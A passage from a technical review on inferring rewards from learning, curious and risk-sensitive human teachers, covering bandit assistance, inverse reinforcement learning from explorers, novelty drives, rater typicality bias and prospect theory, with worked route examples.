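Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can still help if the teacher asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. In certain scheduled rounds, the robot ignores her requests and pulls each arm in turn. These rounds become rarer over time but never stop. In every other round, it pulls the arm she has asked for most often. The scheduled pulls give her accurate averages, so her most frequent request eventually becomes the best arm. The scheduled rounds become a negligible share of the total, and the pair's average regret goes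 to zero.

The proof fails without the scheduled pulls. With a noisy expert, pulling the most requested arm keeps the expected total regret finite however long the pair plays. But with a learner who always asks for the arm with the best average so far, the pair can get stuck on a worse arm. In the example with A closed, the driver's first trip down C yields nothing half the time. When that happens, she asks for B on every later trip, and the robot agrees and loses 3 per trip forever.

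In another version, the robot moved first and could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The robots that Chan and colleagues trained to help learners first pulled each arm equally often so that the person could see its payoffs. They then watched her choose, and finally pulled the arm they identified as the best. Robots trained to help noisy experts skipped the first step.

A person who plays well alone is not necessarily the easiest to help. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best arm, so when she plays alone, her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But when rewards are only 1 or 0, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from her next request and use this information to play as well as any strategy can. With a trained robot, her regret was 3.5 over 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help.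 Across the simulated learners, regret was lower when a learner's first few requests carried more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

This advantage depends on the robot being able to override the player. When her choices took effect directly, she was a less useful partner, because switching after a loss could mean pulling a bad arm.

The robot also needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. A robot trained for the ε-greedy learner helped all four of the weaker learners, but a robot trained for near-optimal play made every learner except the upper-credible-limit learner worse off. The ε-greedy learner benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model.

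### Estimating gaps from exploration

An expert who always takes route A reveals only that A is best. A teacher who is still learning gradually stops taking the other routes, and how long that takes depends on how much worse they are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) use that time to estimate the differences in reward between the routes.

The average of n payoffs has an error of roughly 1/√n. To find out that an arm is worse by Δ, the player needs this error to shrink to about Δ, which takes around 1/Δ² pulls. She also has to guard against unlucky runs over all T rounds, which adds a factor of log T. A good strategy therefore pulls an inferior arm roughly

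n ≈ c log T / Δ²

times, where c is a constant. If one inferior arm gets four times as many pulls as another, its gap is about half as large.

This rule of thumb is not enough because c depends on the player's strategy and can differ from arm to arm. If the observer uses the wrong c, the estimated gap is wrong by a fixed proportion, however long the observer watches. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the observer knows the player's strategy.

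One strategy they study is the upper-confidence rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the player adds a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to each arm's average payoff so far, where n is the number of times she has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest total. Rarely tried arms have large bonuses, so she returns to them from time to time.

Suppose the driver follows this rule for 10,000 trips, with pay divided by 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Each trip reduces the bonus of the route she takes, so the three totals stay close together. If two routes have the same total, the one with the lower average has a bonus that is larger by the difference between the averages. If each route's average is close to its true value, her trips divide up about as follows, with bonuses converted back to the original pay scale.

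| Route | Trips | Bonus | Bonus minus A's bonus | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,800 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1,900 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The observer can calculate the bonuses from the trip counts alone. The rule of thumb is less accurate here. C gets 6.3 times as many trips as B, so the rule puts B's gap at 2.5 times C's, but the true ratio is four. The rule ignores A's bonus, which is still significant after 10,000 trips.

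Guo and colleagues measure the bonuses at the last point where the player switches from the inferior arm back to the best arm, the one she pulls most. The inferior arm had the higher total just before the switch, and the best arm did soon afterwards, so the totals must have been nearly equal. A similar method works for a player who tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops one once it has fallen clearly behind. In both cases the observer can recover only the gaps between the payoffs, not the payoffs themselves.

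The estimates are still subject to luck. C's average over 1,900 trips will typically be off by about 0.2, and the observer's estimate of its gap will be off by about as much. Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound for yes-or-no payoffs with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such set of arms, there is another set such that every method has an expected error of at least

1 / (16√n)

on one of the two, where n is the expected number of times the player pulls the arm in question. Knowing the player's strategy does not get round this limit. Their own method comes close to it, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n apart from a logarithmic factor, which is nearly as good as seeing the payoffs and averaging them.

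In simulations by Guo and colleagues, players who explored more were easier to learn from. With two arms, the average squared error fell in proportion to the player's regret, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the player pulled them least. They also simulated a laboratory choosing among as many as 20 ways of charging a battery, using lifetimes based on real experiments and physical simulations. An observer could estimate the lifetimes from the order of the tests alone, and the estimates improved as testing went on.

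### When exploration helps

These results show that a player's exploration can help an observer, but only if it responds to what she finds. The new driver who tries each route ten times and then settles on A would make the same first 30 trips whatever reward each route gave. Her choices show which route did best in the trial, but not how much worse the others were. Guo and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the player chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds (100 rounds if T is 1,000) and then commits to the best arm. This is a no-regret strategy, but no observer can learn the gaps in reward between the arms from it.

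Even when the method works, it can be very slow. Halving the error takes four times as many pulls of the inferior arm, and an efficient player's pulls of that arm grow only with log T. In the long run, the observer would therefore have to watch for T⁴ rounds instead of T, such as a trillion instead of a thousand. The observer can learn faster only if the player explores more than she needs to, which reduces her reward. In the 10,000-trip example, exploration cost the driver 3,100 in pay, about 3% of what she could have earned by always taking A.

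The observer also has to know how large the teacher's bonuses are. If they are all twice as large as the observer thinks, the estimated gaps will be half their true size, but their ratios will still be correct. That may be enough to say one route is twice as far behind as another. But if the teacher has an extra reason to try B, such as enjoying novelty, B's gap will look too small compared with C's.

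### Assuming less about the learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that an observer who knows only that the learner's strategy is no-regret can identify the best action, but in general can learn nothing more about the rewards. For example, a learner who always takes route A has no regret whether the other routes give no reward or the same reward as A.

The observer can easily find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret of these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's. A robot that only has to choose among the same three routes needs nothing else. But if a toll changed the reward for route A, the robot would also need the differences between the routes' rewards.

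The paper has a more positive result for learners who follow the exponential formula. Such a learner chooses each action according to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. The observer counts how often she chooses each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies under the formula. The observer's average error goes to zero. The paper proves a similar result for tasks with many states, where the observer counts actions separately in each state.

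Under the formula, the driver still takes C, and occasionally B, even after she knows their rewards. In this case, the observer learns the gaps between rewards from these lasting mistakes, not from her exploration. Her early trials only distort the frequencies until later trips outweigh them. If she eventually stopped making mistakes and took A every time, the method would not work. It also needs the value of β, and its guarantee is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the actions. The proofs assume that each action always gives the same reward, so they do not cover a gamble like route C.

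### Recovering beliefs instead of payoffs

A learner acts on her current beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover these beliefs. They imagine watching a friend play a row of slot machines and inferring from her choices alone how much better she thinks one machine is than another.

Their method is for a player who chooses arms at random in proportion to how promising each one seems, as in Thompson sampling. The observer first estimates the probability that she chooses each arm, then calculates how uncertain she is about that arm. In their model, uncertainty depends on how often she has tried an arm and not on the rewards it gave, so the observer can work it out from her choices.

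Suppose only A and B are open, and the driver takes A 84% of the time and B 16% of the time. These probabilities correspond to positions +1 and −1 on the bell curve. If her uncertainty about pay is 1 for A and 2 for B, the observer multiplies each position by the matching uncertainty and subtracts, which gives 1 − (−2) = 3. She therefore believes A pays 3 more than B, although the true difference is 4. If both uncertainties were half as large, the same choice probabilities would mean she believed the difference was 1.5.

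This calculation becomes unreliable once she strongly favours one route. If the observer thinks she takes A 50.9% of the time when the true figure is 50%, the error hardly matters. Mistaking 99% for 99.9%, an equally large error, shifts the position on the bell curve more than thirty times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only rounds in which the player picks an arm other than her favourite and has a reasonable chance of choosing either. These rounds become rare as she learns.

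Their main error measure adds up the errors in these rounds and divides by the total number of rounds. It falls over time, but much of the drop is because fewer rounds count. In their simulations with four arms, the average error in the rounds that counted levelled off.

An observer also can't easily estimate a probability from a single choice. In one experiment, Petriconi and colleagues simulated players who updated their beliefs only once every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, so that the observer could count choices in between. In another, they gave the observer the exact probabilities. They also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20 to 100 choices, but have no proof that this works while the player is still learning. A real driver updates her beliefs after every trip, so an observer would have to estimate her choice probabilities while they are changing.

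The teacher's beliefs are useful for predicting what she will do next, and they can help a second learner get started on the same task even if they are partly wrong. But a robot that treated them as the task reward would copy her errors. If C had given her no reward on most of her early trips, the observer would correctly infer that she thought C was poor, but the robot would still need other information to learn that C's reward averages 9.

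### What the observer must know

All of these methods assume something about how the person learns. Guo and colleagues' method requires the observer to know the person's strategy, and recovering the gaps exactly also requires knowing the strategy's constants. Petriconi and colleagues' method allows strategies that only approximate their model, but the observer still needs to know the player's initial uncertainty and how much payoffs vary.

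Methods for longer tasks have similar requirements. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of improving policies and looks for a reward that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions, but assumes that she improves by a particular gradient method and that the observer knows her step sizes. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program, but someone would first have to measure how a person learns before applying them to her.

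The problem is also easier in auctions, where the observer knows the rules and only needs to learn how much each bidder values what is being sold. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) infers these values, assuming only that bidders have little regret. This works despite the negative result for no-regret learners because the observer can use the rules to calculate how any bid would have turned out for a bidder with a given value.

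### Evidence from people

The four main studies provide no direct evidence about human teachers. Chan and colleagues used simulated people and list this as a significant limitation. Guo and colleagues tested simulated players that followed fixed rules, and note that people are known to randomise their choices, which their method does not yet handle. Petriconi and colleagues also used simulations, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is theoretical.

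Researchers have applied related methods to people. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the low-regret approach to bidders in an auction experiment, choosing for each bidder the value between 1 and 60 that gave their bids the least regret. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies decisions that depend on the circumstances of each case, with the allocation of livers for transplant as its main application. It examines how the decision-makers' knowledge changed over the years, which is closer to recovering beliefs than true payoffs.

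*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) paired people with software agents that made suggestions in a bandit task. People did much better with an agent slightly more skilled than they were, and could do much worse with one that was equally skilled. The results also suggested that people explore in different ways. If so, a robot that assumes everyone follows the same learning rule will misinterpret some of its teachers' choices. However, the software in this study advised people rather than inferring rewards from their choices.

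Even the studies of people mostly show how they act for themselves, rather than how they teach. A trainer who scores a robot while still working out which route is best might reward it for trying a route she is unsure about, or might score only the result she sees. None of these methods models how she would choose between the two.

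## Teachers drawn to novelty

The new driver explored because she needed to know each route's reward, whereas the curious teacher wants to try B simply because it is unfamiliar, even after reading the full reward table.

A teacher's curiosity does more or less harm depending on what attracts her and how soon the attraction wears off. Machine-learning researchers have defined several kinds of curiosity precisely because they build curiosity into agents to make the agents explore.

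### Novelty, surprise and information gain

An intrinsic reward is one that a person or agent generates internally, unlike a wage or a game score. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared three intrinsic rewards in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

Novelty measures how rarely someone has been in a state. If p(s) is the share of her past visits that went to state s, then

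novelty = −ln p(s)

Surprise measures how unexpected the new state s′ is, given the state she was in and the action she took:

surprise = −ln p(s′ | s, a)

Information gain measures how much the step changed her beliefs about where that action leads:

information gain = sum over s′ of p_before(s′) × ln(p_before(s′) / p_after(s′))

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities she gives each possible next state before and after the step.

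Suppose a driver has made 90 trips by route A, 9 by route C and 1 by route B. If each route counts as a state, A has a novelty of 0.1, C of 2.4 and B of 4.6. Surprise ranks C above B once she knows B's fixed pay. B then has a surprise of 0, while each of C's two equally likely results has a surprise of 0.69, even on her thousandth trip. But she soon has little left to learn about C. If she starts by assuming even odds and adjusts them a little after each result, her first trip has an information gain of about 0.06. After five wins and five losses, the next trip has a gain of 0.003, and after 50 of each, the gain is 0.00005.

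### The noisy TV problem

An agent that explores by seeking surprise will stay in front of a television showing random images, because it can never predict the next one. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes this well-known "noisy TV problem" for agents whose reward is the error in their own predictions. Route C is a small example of the same problem.

Novelty can fail in the same way if the television shows many images, because each one appears rarely. If an agent spends as much time on 50 random images as in one ordinary room, each image gets a fiftieth of the room's visits, so its novelty is higher by ln 50, or about 3.9. Information gain is safer, since an agent that has learned the odds of each image gains almost no information by watching longer.

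*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the agent knows from the start that the television is useless. A machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, it isn't told, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours whose odds it already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes, so play offers no information that inspection lacks.

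An agent that maximises surprise always chooses play, whatever its discount factor. An agent with a bonus for rarely seen observations does the same if the run lasts at least 64 steps. Viteri and colleagues also construct cases in which maximising certain kinds of information gain leads an agent to collect less evidence than it could. Adding up the gains without discounting avoids this problem when there are finitely many possibilities to tell apart.

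### A maze with a random region

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a noisy TV into an experiment with people. Participants moved through 61 states, each shown as an image, by clicking one of three disks below the image. Three of the states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew these values and that they had to reach a goal five times, but they did not know how many states there were or how the states were connected.

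Six states formed a path to the goals. A wrong click on the path could lead to one of two "trap" states, whose only exit led back to the start. From the fourth state on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 states. Inside it, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 states at random.

The end of the path led to the same goal in all but about one in 100 million cases. The researchers had assigned the goals' values at random, so this goal was worth 2 francs to 21 of the 57 participants they analysed, 3 francs to 19 and 4 francs to 17. After finding it once, participants could return to it four more times or look for something better. The 2-franc group could hope to double its pay, while the 4-franc group knew it had already found the best goal.

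When their goal was worth less, people searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the goal's value. The 2-franc group's searches did not appear to get shorter from the second round to the fifth, although the evidence for a flat trend was only moderate (a Bayes factor of 3.7).

These participants had a good monetary reason to keep looking. They could reasonably assume that the better goals were reachable, and one of the 50 images might have led to them. But money does not explain why they kept returning to the random region. An ideal agent seeking information gain would have worked out the region's structure and gradually lost interest.

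The 4-franc group had no monetary reason to search, yet some of its members still spent time in the random region. This is the clearest evidence in the study that people pursue novelty for its own sake, but it comes from part of a group of 17. That count leaves out three members who took more than three times as many actions as the group's average, which the researchers treated as a sign of inattention. They may be right, but someone very curious about the images could have behaved the same way.

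Participants could also have searched for a long time because they were lost. To check, the researchers asked them at the end to draw the connections between a selection of the images. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. By the end, then, most people knew roughly how to get back to the goal, but the test didn't measure how well they knew the way when the second round began.

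The researchers then fitted four models to the participants' choices. Each model chose actions with probability proportional to

exp(β_ext Q_ext + β_int Q_int)

where Q_ext is the expected future money and Q_int the expected future intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward was novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty was the best model for most people, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. It had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a good summary of the data that may not reflect how people actually think.

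This model has the same form as the sum r + λw, with λ equal to β_int/β_ext. How much people explored depended on what they still hoped to find, so a λ measured on one task may be wrong for another.

People were also drawn to new things in earlier experiments with simpler tasks. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 paper by some of the same researchers, found that in a maze with no random region, novelty explained people's choices better than surprise or uncertainty did. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that paid off half the time. They chose a new option on more than 40% of trials, although their experience suggested that it would pay off only 20% of the time. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the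 model that best fitted people's choices gave new images a higher starting value than familiar ones. In such a model, the advantage wears off as experience replaces the starting value.

### Play without a goal

All of these participants were working for a reward. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had no assigned task and saw no score. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults spent up to 20 minutes playing Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. On average, the children took more than 1,300 actions and the adults more than 2,700.

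The researchers measured progress by how much of the map players covered and how many of the game's hidden milestones they reached, such as making a pickaxe. They compared progress with three intrinsic objectives. The first was entropy, the average novelty of the states a player visited. The second was information gain, which they measured with a simple count in which trying an action N times in a given state scores ln(1 + N), so each repeat adds less. The third was empowerment, which measures how much a player's actions control what happens next. It is zero when every action has the same result, and high when each of many actions reliably leads to a different result.

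Adults who reached more milestones scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Children's progress correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, possibly because children tried many actions that had no effect. The 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, reported no significant link between information gain and progress for people in general, so the adult result is new in the journal version and deserves some caution.

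These correlations don't show what the players wanted, because a player who is more skilled or does more will see more states and reach more milestones whatever her motive. The players also set goals for themselves. Among those who talked to themselves enough to analyse, 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults' expressed a goal, such as getting meat or cutting down a tree. Children who voiced more goals reached more milestones (a correlation of 0.80), but this analysis included only ten children. Someone who demonstrates a game without instructions may therefore be pursuing a series of her own small tasks, and a system that infers a single reward from her actions would blend them.

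Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked which software agents behave most like people. They recorded up to seven agents in each of four games: Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood. The agents sought the game's reward, novelty or both, except for one that acted at random and one that did nothing. They measured an agent's similarity to humans as the number of distinct screens that both it and human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen.

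| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Entropy of the screens seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

All three intrinsic measures (entropy, information gain and empowerment) correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with human similarity than task reward did, while empowerment and task reward correlated with it about equally. This suggests that a learner cannot explain human play by the game's score alone.

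The result is weaker than the high correlations suggest. They rest on 26 pairs of agent and game, including an agent that did nothing, which scored lowest on human similarity in every game and so would strengthen any correlation. Even after the researchers shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, the most human-like agent shared only about 3.5% of its screens with people, partly because the human recordings were much shorter. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the players had received. Above all, the study measured which screens people saw, not why they went there. An agent that visits many places will see the same screens as people more often, whatever those people are looking for.

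### What a learner would infer from route B

Suppose only A and B are open, and a driver values each trip at its pay plus a bonus for novelty. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, discuss a common formula for such a bonus:

bonus = k / √N

where N is the number of visits to a state and k sets the strength of the bonus. Here N includes the trip she is considering. Let k be 5.4, the value of the curious teacher's initial interest in B, and suppose she knows A so well that its bonus is negligible. If she judges each trip separately and follows the exponential formula with β = 1, her interest in B fades quickly.

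| Next visit to B | Bonus | Chance that she picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.4 | 80% |
| 2nd | 3.8 | 45% |
| 4th | 2.7 | 21% |
| 9th | 1.8 | 10% |
| 100th | 0.5 | 3% |

The standard learner assumes that each route has a fixed reward. The teacher takes route B about 4 times in her first 12 trips, 13 times in her first 100 and 54 times in her first 1,000. From these counts, the learner infers that route A is better by 0.7, then 1.9, then 2.9. The true difference is 4, so each estimate is too low, but the estimates improve with more trips, and a robot that uses any of them will take A.

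Now suppose B has just opened, and 1,000 drivers who know A well each contribute a single trip. B is new to all of them, so 80% take it, and the learner estimates that B is better by 1.39. Adding more drivers won't help, because no driver contributes enough trips for the novelty to wear off. A project that collects a few choices from each of many people could therefore infer a lasting preference for B when each person's interest would fade within a few trips.

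Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that a bonus like this is not a fixed function of the state, which makes it hard for an agent to maximise. They added the visit counts to the state, and their agents explored better as a result. A reward model that used visit counts would still learn the driver's curiosity as part of the reward, but the robot would lose much less because of it. A robot that knows A well and counts its own visits would value its first trip by B at 11.4, compared with 10 for A, and its second at 9.8. It would take B once, lose 4, and then return to A for good. In a city full of new streets, the same robot might lose reward by trying each one. The designers would also need to know what the driver had seen before they started recording her.

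*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of curious mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints. The method assumes that a mouse switches between several intentions, each with its own reward. Under the intention labelled "exploring", the inferred policy tends to keep the mouse in the labyrinth. A robot that followed this policy would linger there too, even if it had nothing left to discover.

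*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) fits a model to the behavior of the water-deprived mice, in which the current intention depends on what the animal has done recently. It finds three intentions, which it interprets as seeking water, going home and exploring. In both papers, "exploring" is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern in the behavior, and the mice were not teaching anyone.

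### Raters who prefer the familiar

Studies of people who judge a machine's output suggest an opposite tendency. Psychologists have long known that people come to like things they meet often, and find text that is easy to process more convincing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this produces a "typicality bias" in the comparisons that companies use to train language models. They describe the reward behind a rater's judgements as

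r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + noise

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r_true is how well the answer does the task. The last important term, π_ref(y | x), is the probability of the answer under a base model, meaning a language model that has not yet had any training on human preferences. The surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a positive α means that raters mark answers down for being surprising. A rater with this bias has an own aim with the opposite sign to curiosity.

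To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07.

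This is strong evidence that raters favoured typical answers, but the reason is less clear. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the true measure of the task, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If typical answers also tend to be clearer, part of α reflects real quality. And an answer typical for a language model may not be familiar to a particular rater.

Training can amplify a small preference of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model (this β is not the rationality parameter). Zhang and colleagues show that among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

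π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With γ = 5, the trained model tells the first joke 88% of the time. The measured values of α don't directly give γ for a real system, because they come from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

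Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias helps explain mode collapse, in which a trained model repeatedly gives nearly the same answer. Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure. This method changes how people use the model but not the learned reward. Mode collapse is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce answers more varied than the human text they are supposed to match.

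### Acting on curiosity and rewarding it

Exploring out of curiosity is different from rewarding an agent for exploring. The people in the maze and in Crafter chose where to go and saw the results themselves, and none of them scored an agent. A trainer who would wander through 50 random images might still press "bad" when a delivery robot wanders, because she wants the parcel to arrive. Or she might press "good" because the robot is showing her something new.

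Even if the trainer does reward novelty, she may reward what is new to her rather than what is new to the robot, while the formulas count only the explorer's visits. If she starts watching after the robot has taken B a hundred times, B is still new to her. If she has already watched ten other robots take B, it is familiar to her on this robot's first trip, and she may be bored with it.

The results on typicality bias come from people evaluating a machine's individual written answers, not an agent moving through a world. They therefore can't show whether trainers would rate a robot lower for taking an unusual route.

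A limited search found no study that gives trainers a novelty or exploration aim and then measures the reward a system learns from them. The maze would suit such an experiment because the value of every goal is known. Participants who had already found the 4-franc goal could score an agent as it moved through the same 61 states. Half would be told to reward only progress towards the goal, and half to reward new discoveries as well. Researchers could also vary how much of the maze each trainer had seen beforehand, to test whether her scores depended on which states the agent had visited or on which she had visited herself.

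## Teachers who seek or avoid risk

A driver who knows route C's odds may avoid it because she can't count on the 18, or choose it because she enjoys the chance of getting it. Either way she is sensitive to risk, meaning she cares about the spread or the extremes of the outcomes as well as the average.

A teacher's attitude to risk affects her feedback only if she is judging something uncertain. A demonstrator does this when she picks a route before knowing what it will yield. Someone comparing two video clips usually doesn't, because each clip shows only what happened. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such clips with real navigation, where the same action can lead to different outcomes.

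### Three ways to value a gamble

Expected utility multiplies the utility u of each outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

EU = sum of p × u(x) over every outcome x

If u(x) = x, this is the average, and the person is risk-neutral. She is risk-averse if each extra unit of pay adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking if it adds more. With the risk-averse u(x) = √x, for example, A is worth 3.2, B 2.4 and C 2.1, so she ranks B above C.

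Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, it includes every outcome, so C is worth its ordinary average of 9. At α = 0.75, it includes the half of C's trips that yield nothing and another quarter that yield 18, so C is worth 4.5/0.75 = 6, the same as B. At α = 0.5 or below, it includes only trips that yield nothing, so C is worth 0.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people choose in experiments. They compare each outcome with a reference point, such as what they expected, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain:

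v(x) = x^k for a gain of x

v(−x) = −L × x^k for a loss of x

They also replace each probability with a weight, which exaggerates small chances:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The standard values are k = 0.88 and L = 2.25, with g = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A gamble with one gain and one loss is worth the sum of w(p) × v for each. (With several gains or several losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of doing at least this badly.)

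### A one-in-a-hundred collision

Suppose the delivery robot can earn a bonus by crossing a crowded square, with a 1% chance of hitting someone. The designers put the cost of a collision at 100, so the risk costs 1 on average and the robot should cross for any bonus above 1. The teacher has the standard loss aversion and probability weighting, but a linear value function (k = 1) to keep the sums simple. She takes the bonus at face value and treats the collision as a separate loss. Her weight for a 1% chance is about 4%, and she counts the loss 2.25 times, so the risk costs her

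0.0397 × 2.25 × 100 = 8.9

She therefore wants the robot to cross only for a bonus above 8.9. A learner that assumes she maximizes expected utility weights a collision by its 1% probability, so it infers a collision cost of about 890, roughly nine times too high. A robot trained on that cost will turn down a bonus of 5 and miss out on an average gain of 4 each time.

The size of the error depends on how likely the collision was in the choices she made.

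| Chance of collision | Teacher's weight | Collision cost the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,890 |
| 1% | 4% | 890 |
| 10% | 17% | 380 |
| 50% | 45% | 200 |

No single cost fits all four rows. A robot that learned a cost of 890 in the square and then moves to a quieter street, where the chance of a collision is 0.1%, will be more cautious than the designers want and less cautious than the teacher wants. The inferred cost also depends on the alternative to risking a collision. If the alternative is a certain loss, such as a fine for late delivery, the teacher multiplies both losses by 2.25, so loss aversion cancels out and the inferred cost at 1% is only about four times too high.

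### When the gamble looks better than the best route

A teacher who enjoys gambles might have the utility u(x) = x²/18, which leaves 0 and 18 unchanged but lowers every value in between. Her utilities are then 5.6 for A, 2 for B and 9 for C. At β = 1 she picks C over A 97% of the time. A learner that gives each route its own score infers that C is better than A by 3.4, when it is actually worse by 1, so the robot takes C on every trip.

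A driver doesn't need unusual tastes to seek risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same person can avoid risk in one frame of reference and seek it in another. With all the standard prospect-theory parameters and a reference point of 0, she values A at 7.6, C at 5.4 and B at 4.8, the same order as their average pay. If a lucky run leads her to think of 18 as normal, her reference point becomes 18. A is then a certain loss of 8, which she values at −14.0, while C offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 18, which she values at −13.0. She picks C 74% of the time, and the learner infers that C is better than A by 1.

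### Two learners in a simulated crowd

Tung and colleagues tested whether a learner does better if its teacher model includes prospect theory. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene, the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times and recorded how close the robot came to people, how far it made them deviate, its progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these five measures, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

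Simulated teachers compared pairs of actions, with choice probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Some valued an action by its expected utility, using a linear utility function. Others followed prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or with stronger ones, including a loss aversion of 3. One learner used an expected-utility model of the teacher and estimated only the five weights. The other estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

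Regret here is the difference in value between the action the simulated teacher would choose and the action the learned model chooses, in scenes left out of training. The prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons from risk-sensitive teachers, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. When the teachers followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did best, because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate extra parameters that brought no benefit.

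These results are preliminary, as Tung and colleagues say, and none of the preferences came from people. In each test, the learner whose formula matched the one that generated the data did best, which is reassuring but not surprising. Low regret shows only that the robot chose much as the teacher would have, and a learner might achieve that without correctly separating her reward from her attitude to risk.

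The experiment is also less suited to very rare accidents than its motivation suggests. In 61% of sets of 50 runs, an event with a 1% chance never occurs, and when it occurs once, the learner and the teacher both treat it as a 2% chance. And the simulated teachers exaggerate small chances more than the driver in the square does, because Tung and colleagues put Tversky and Kahneman's values into a later weighting formula by Drazen Prelec. That formula turns 1% into 6% or 8%, depending on the value of g.

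### Risk aversion that looks like habit

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) found evidence that interpreting real people's choices with a risk-neutral model gives misleading results. They reanalysed the choices of 792 people in the two-step task, a well-known psychology experiment. On each of 200 trials, a participant chose between two options, each of which led to one of two second stages with a 70% chance and to the other with a 30% chance. She then chose again and either won or didn't. The chance of winning from each final option drifted over time, so she could never be sure of it.

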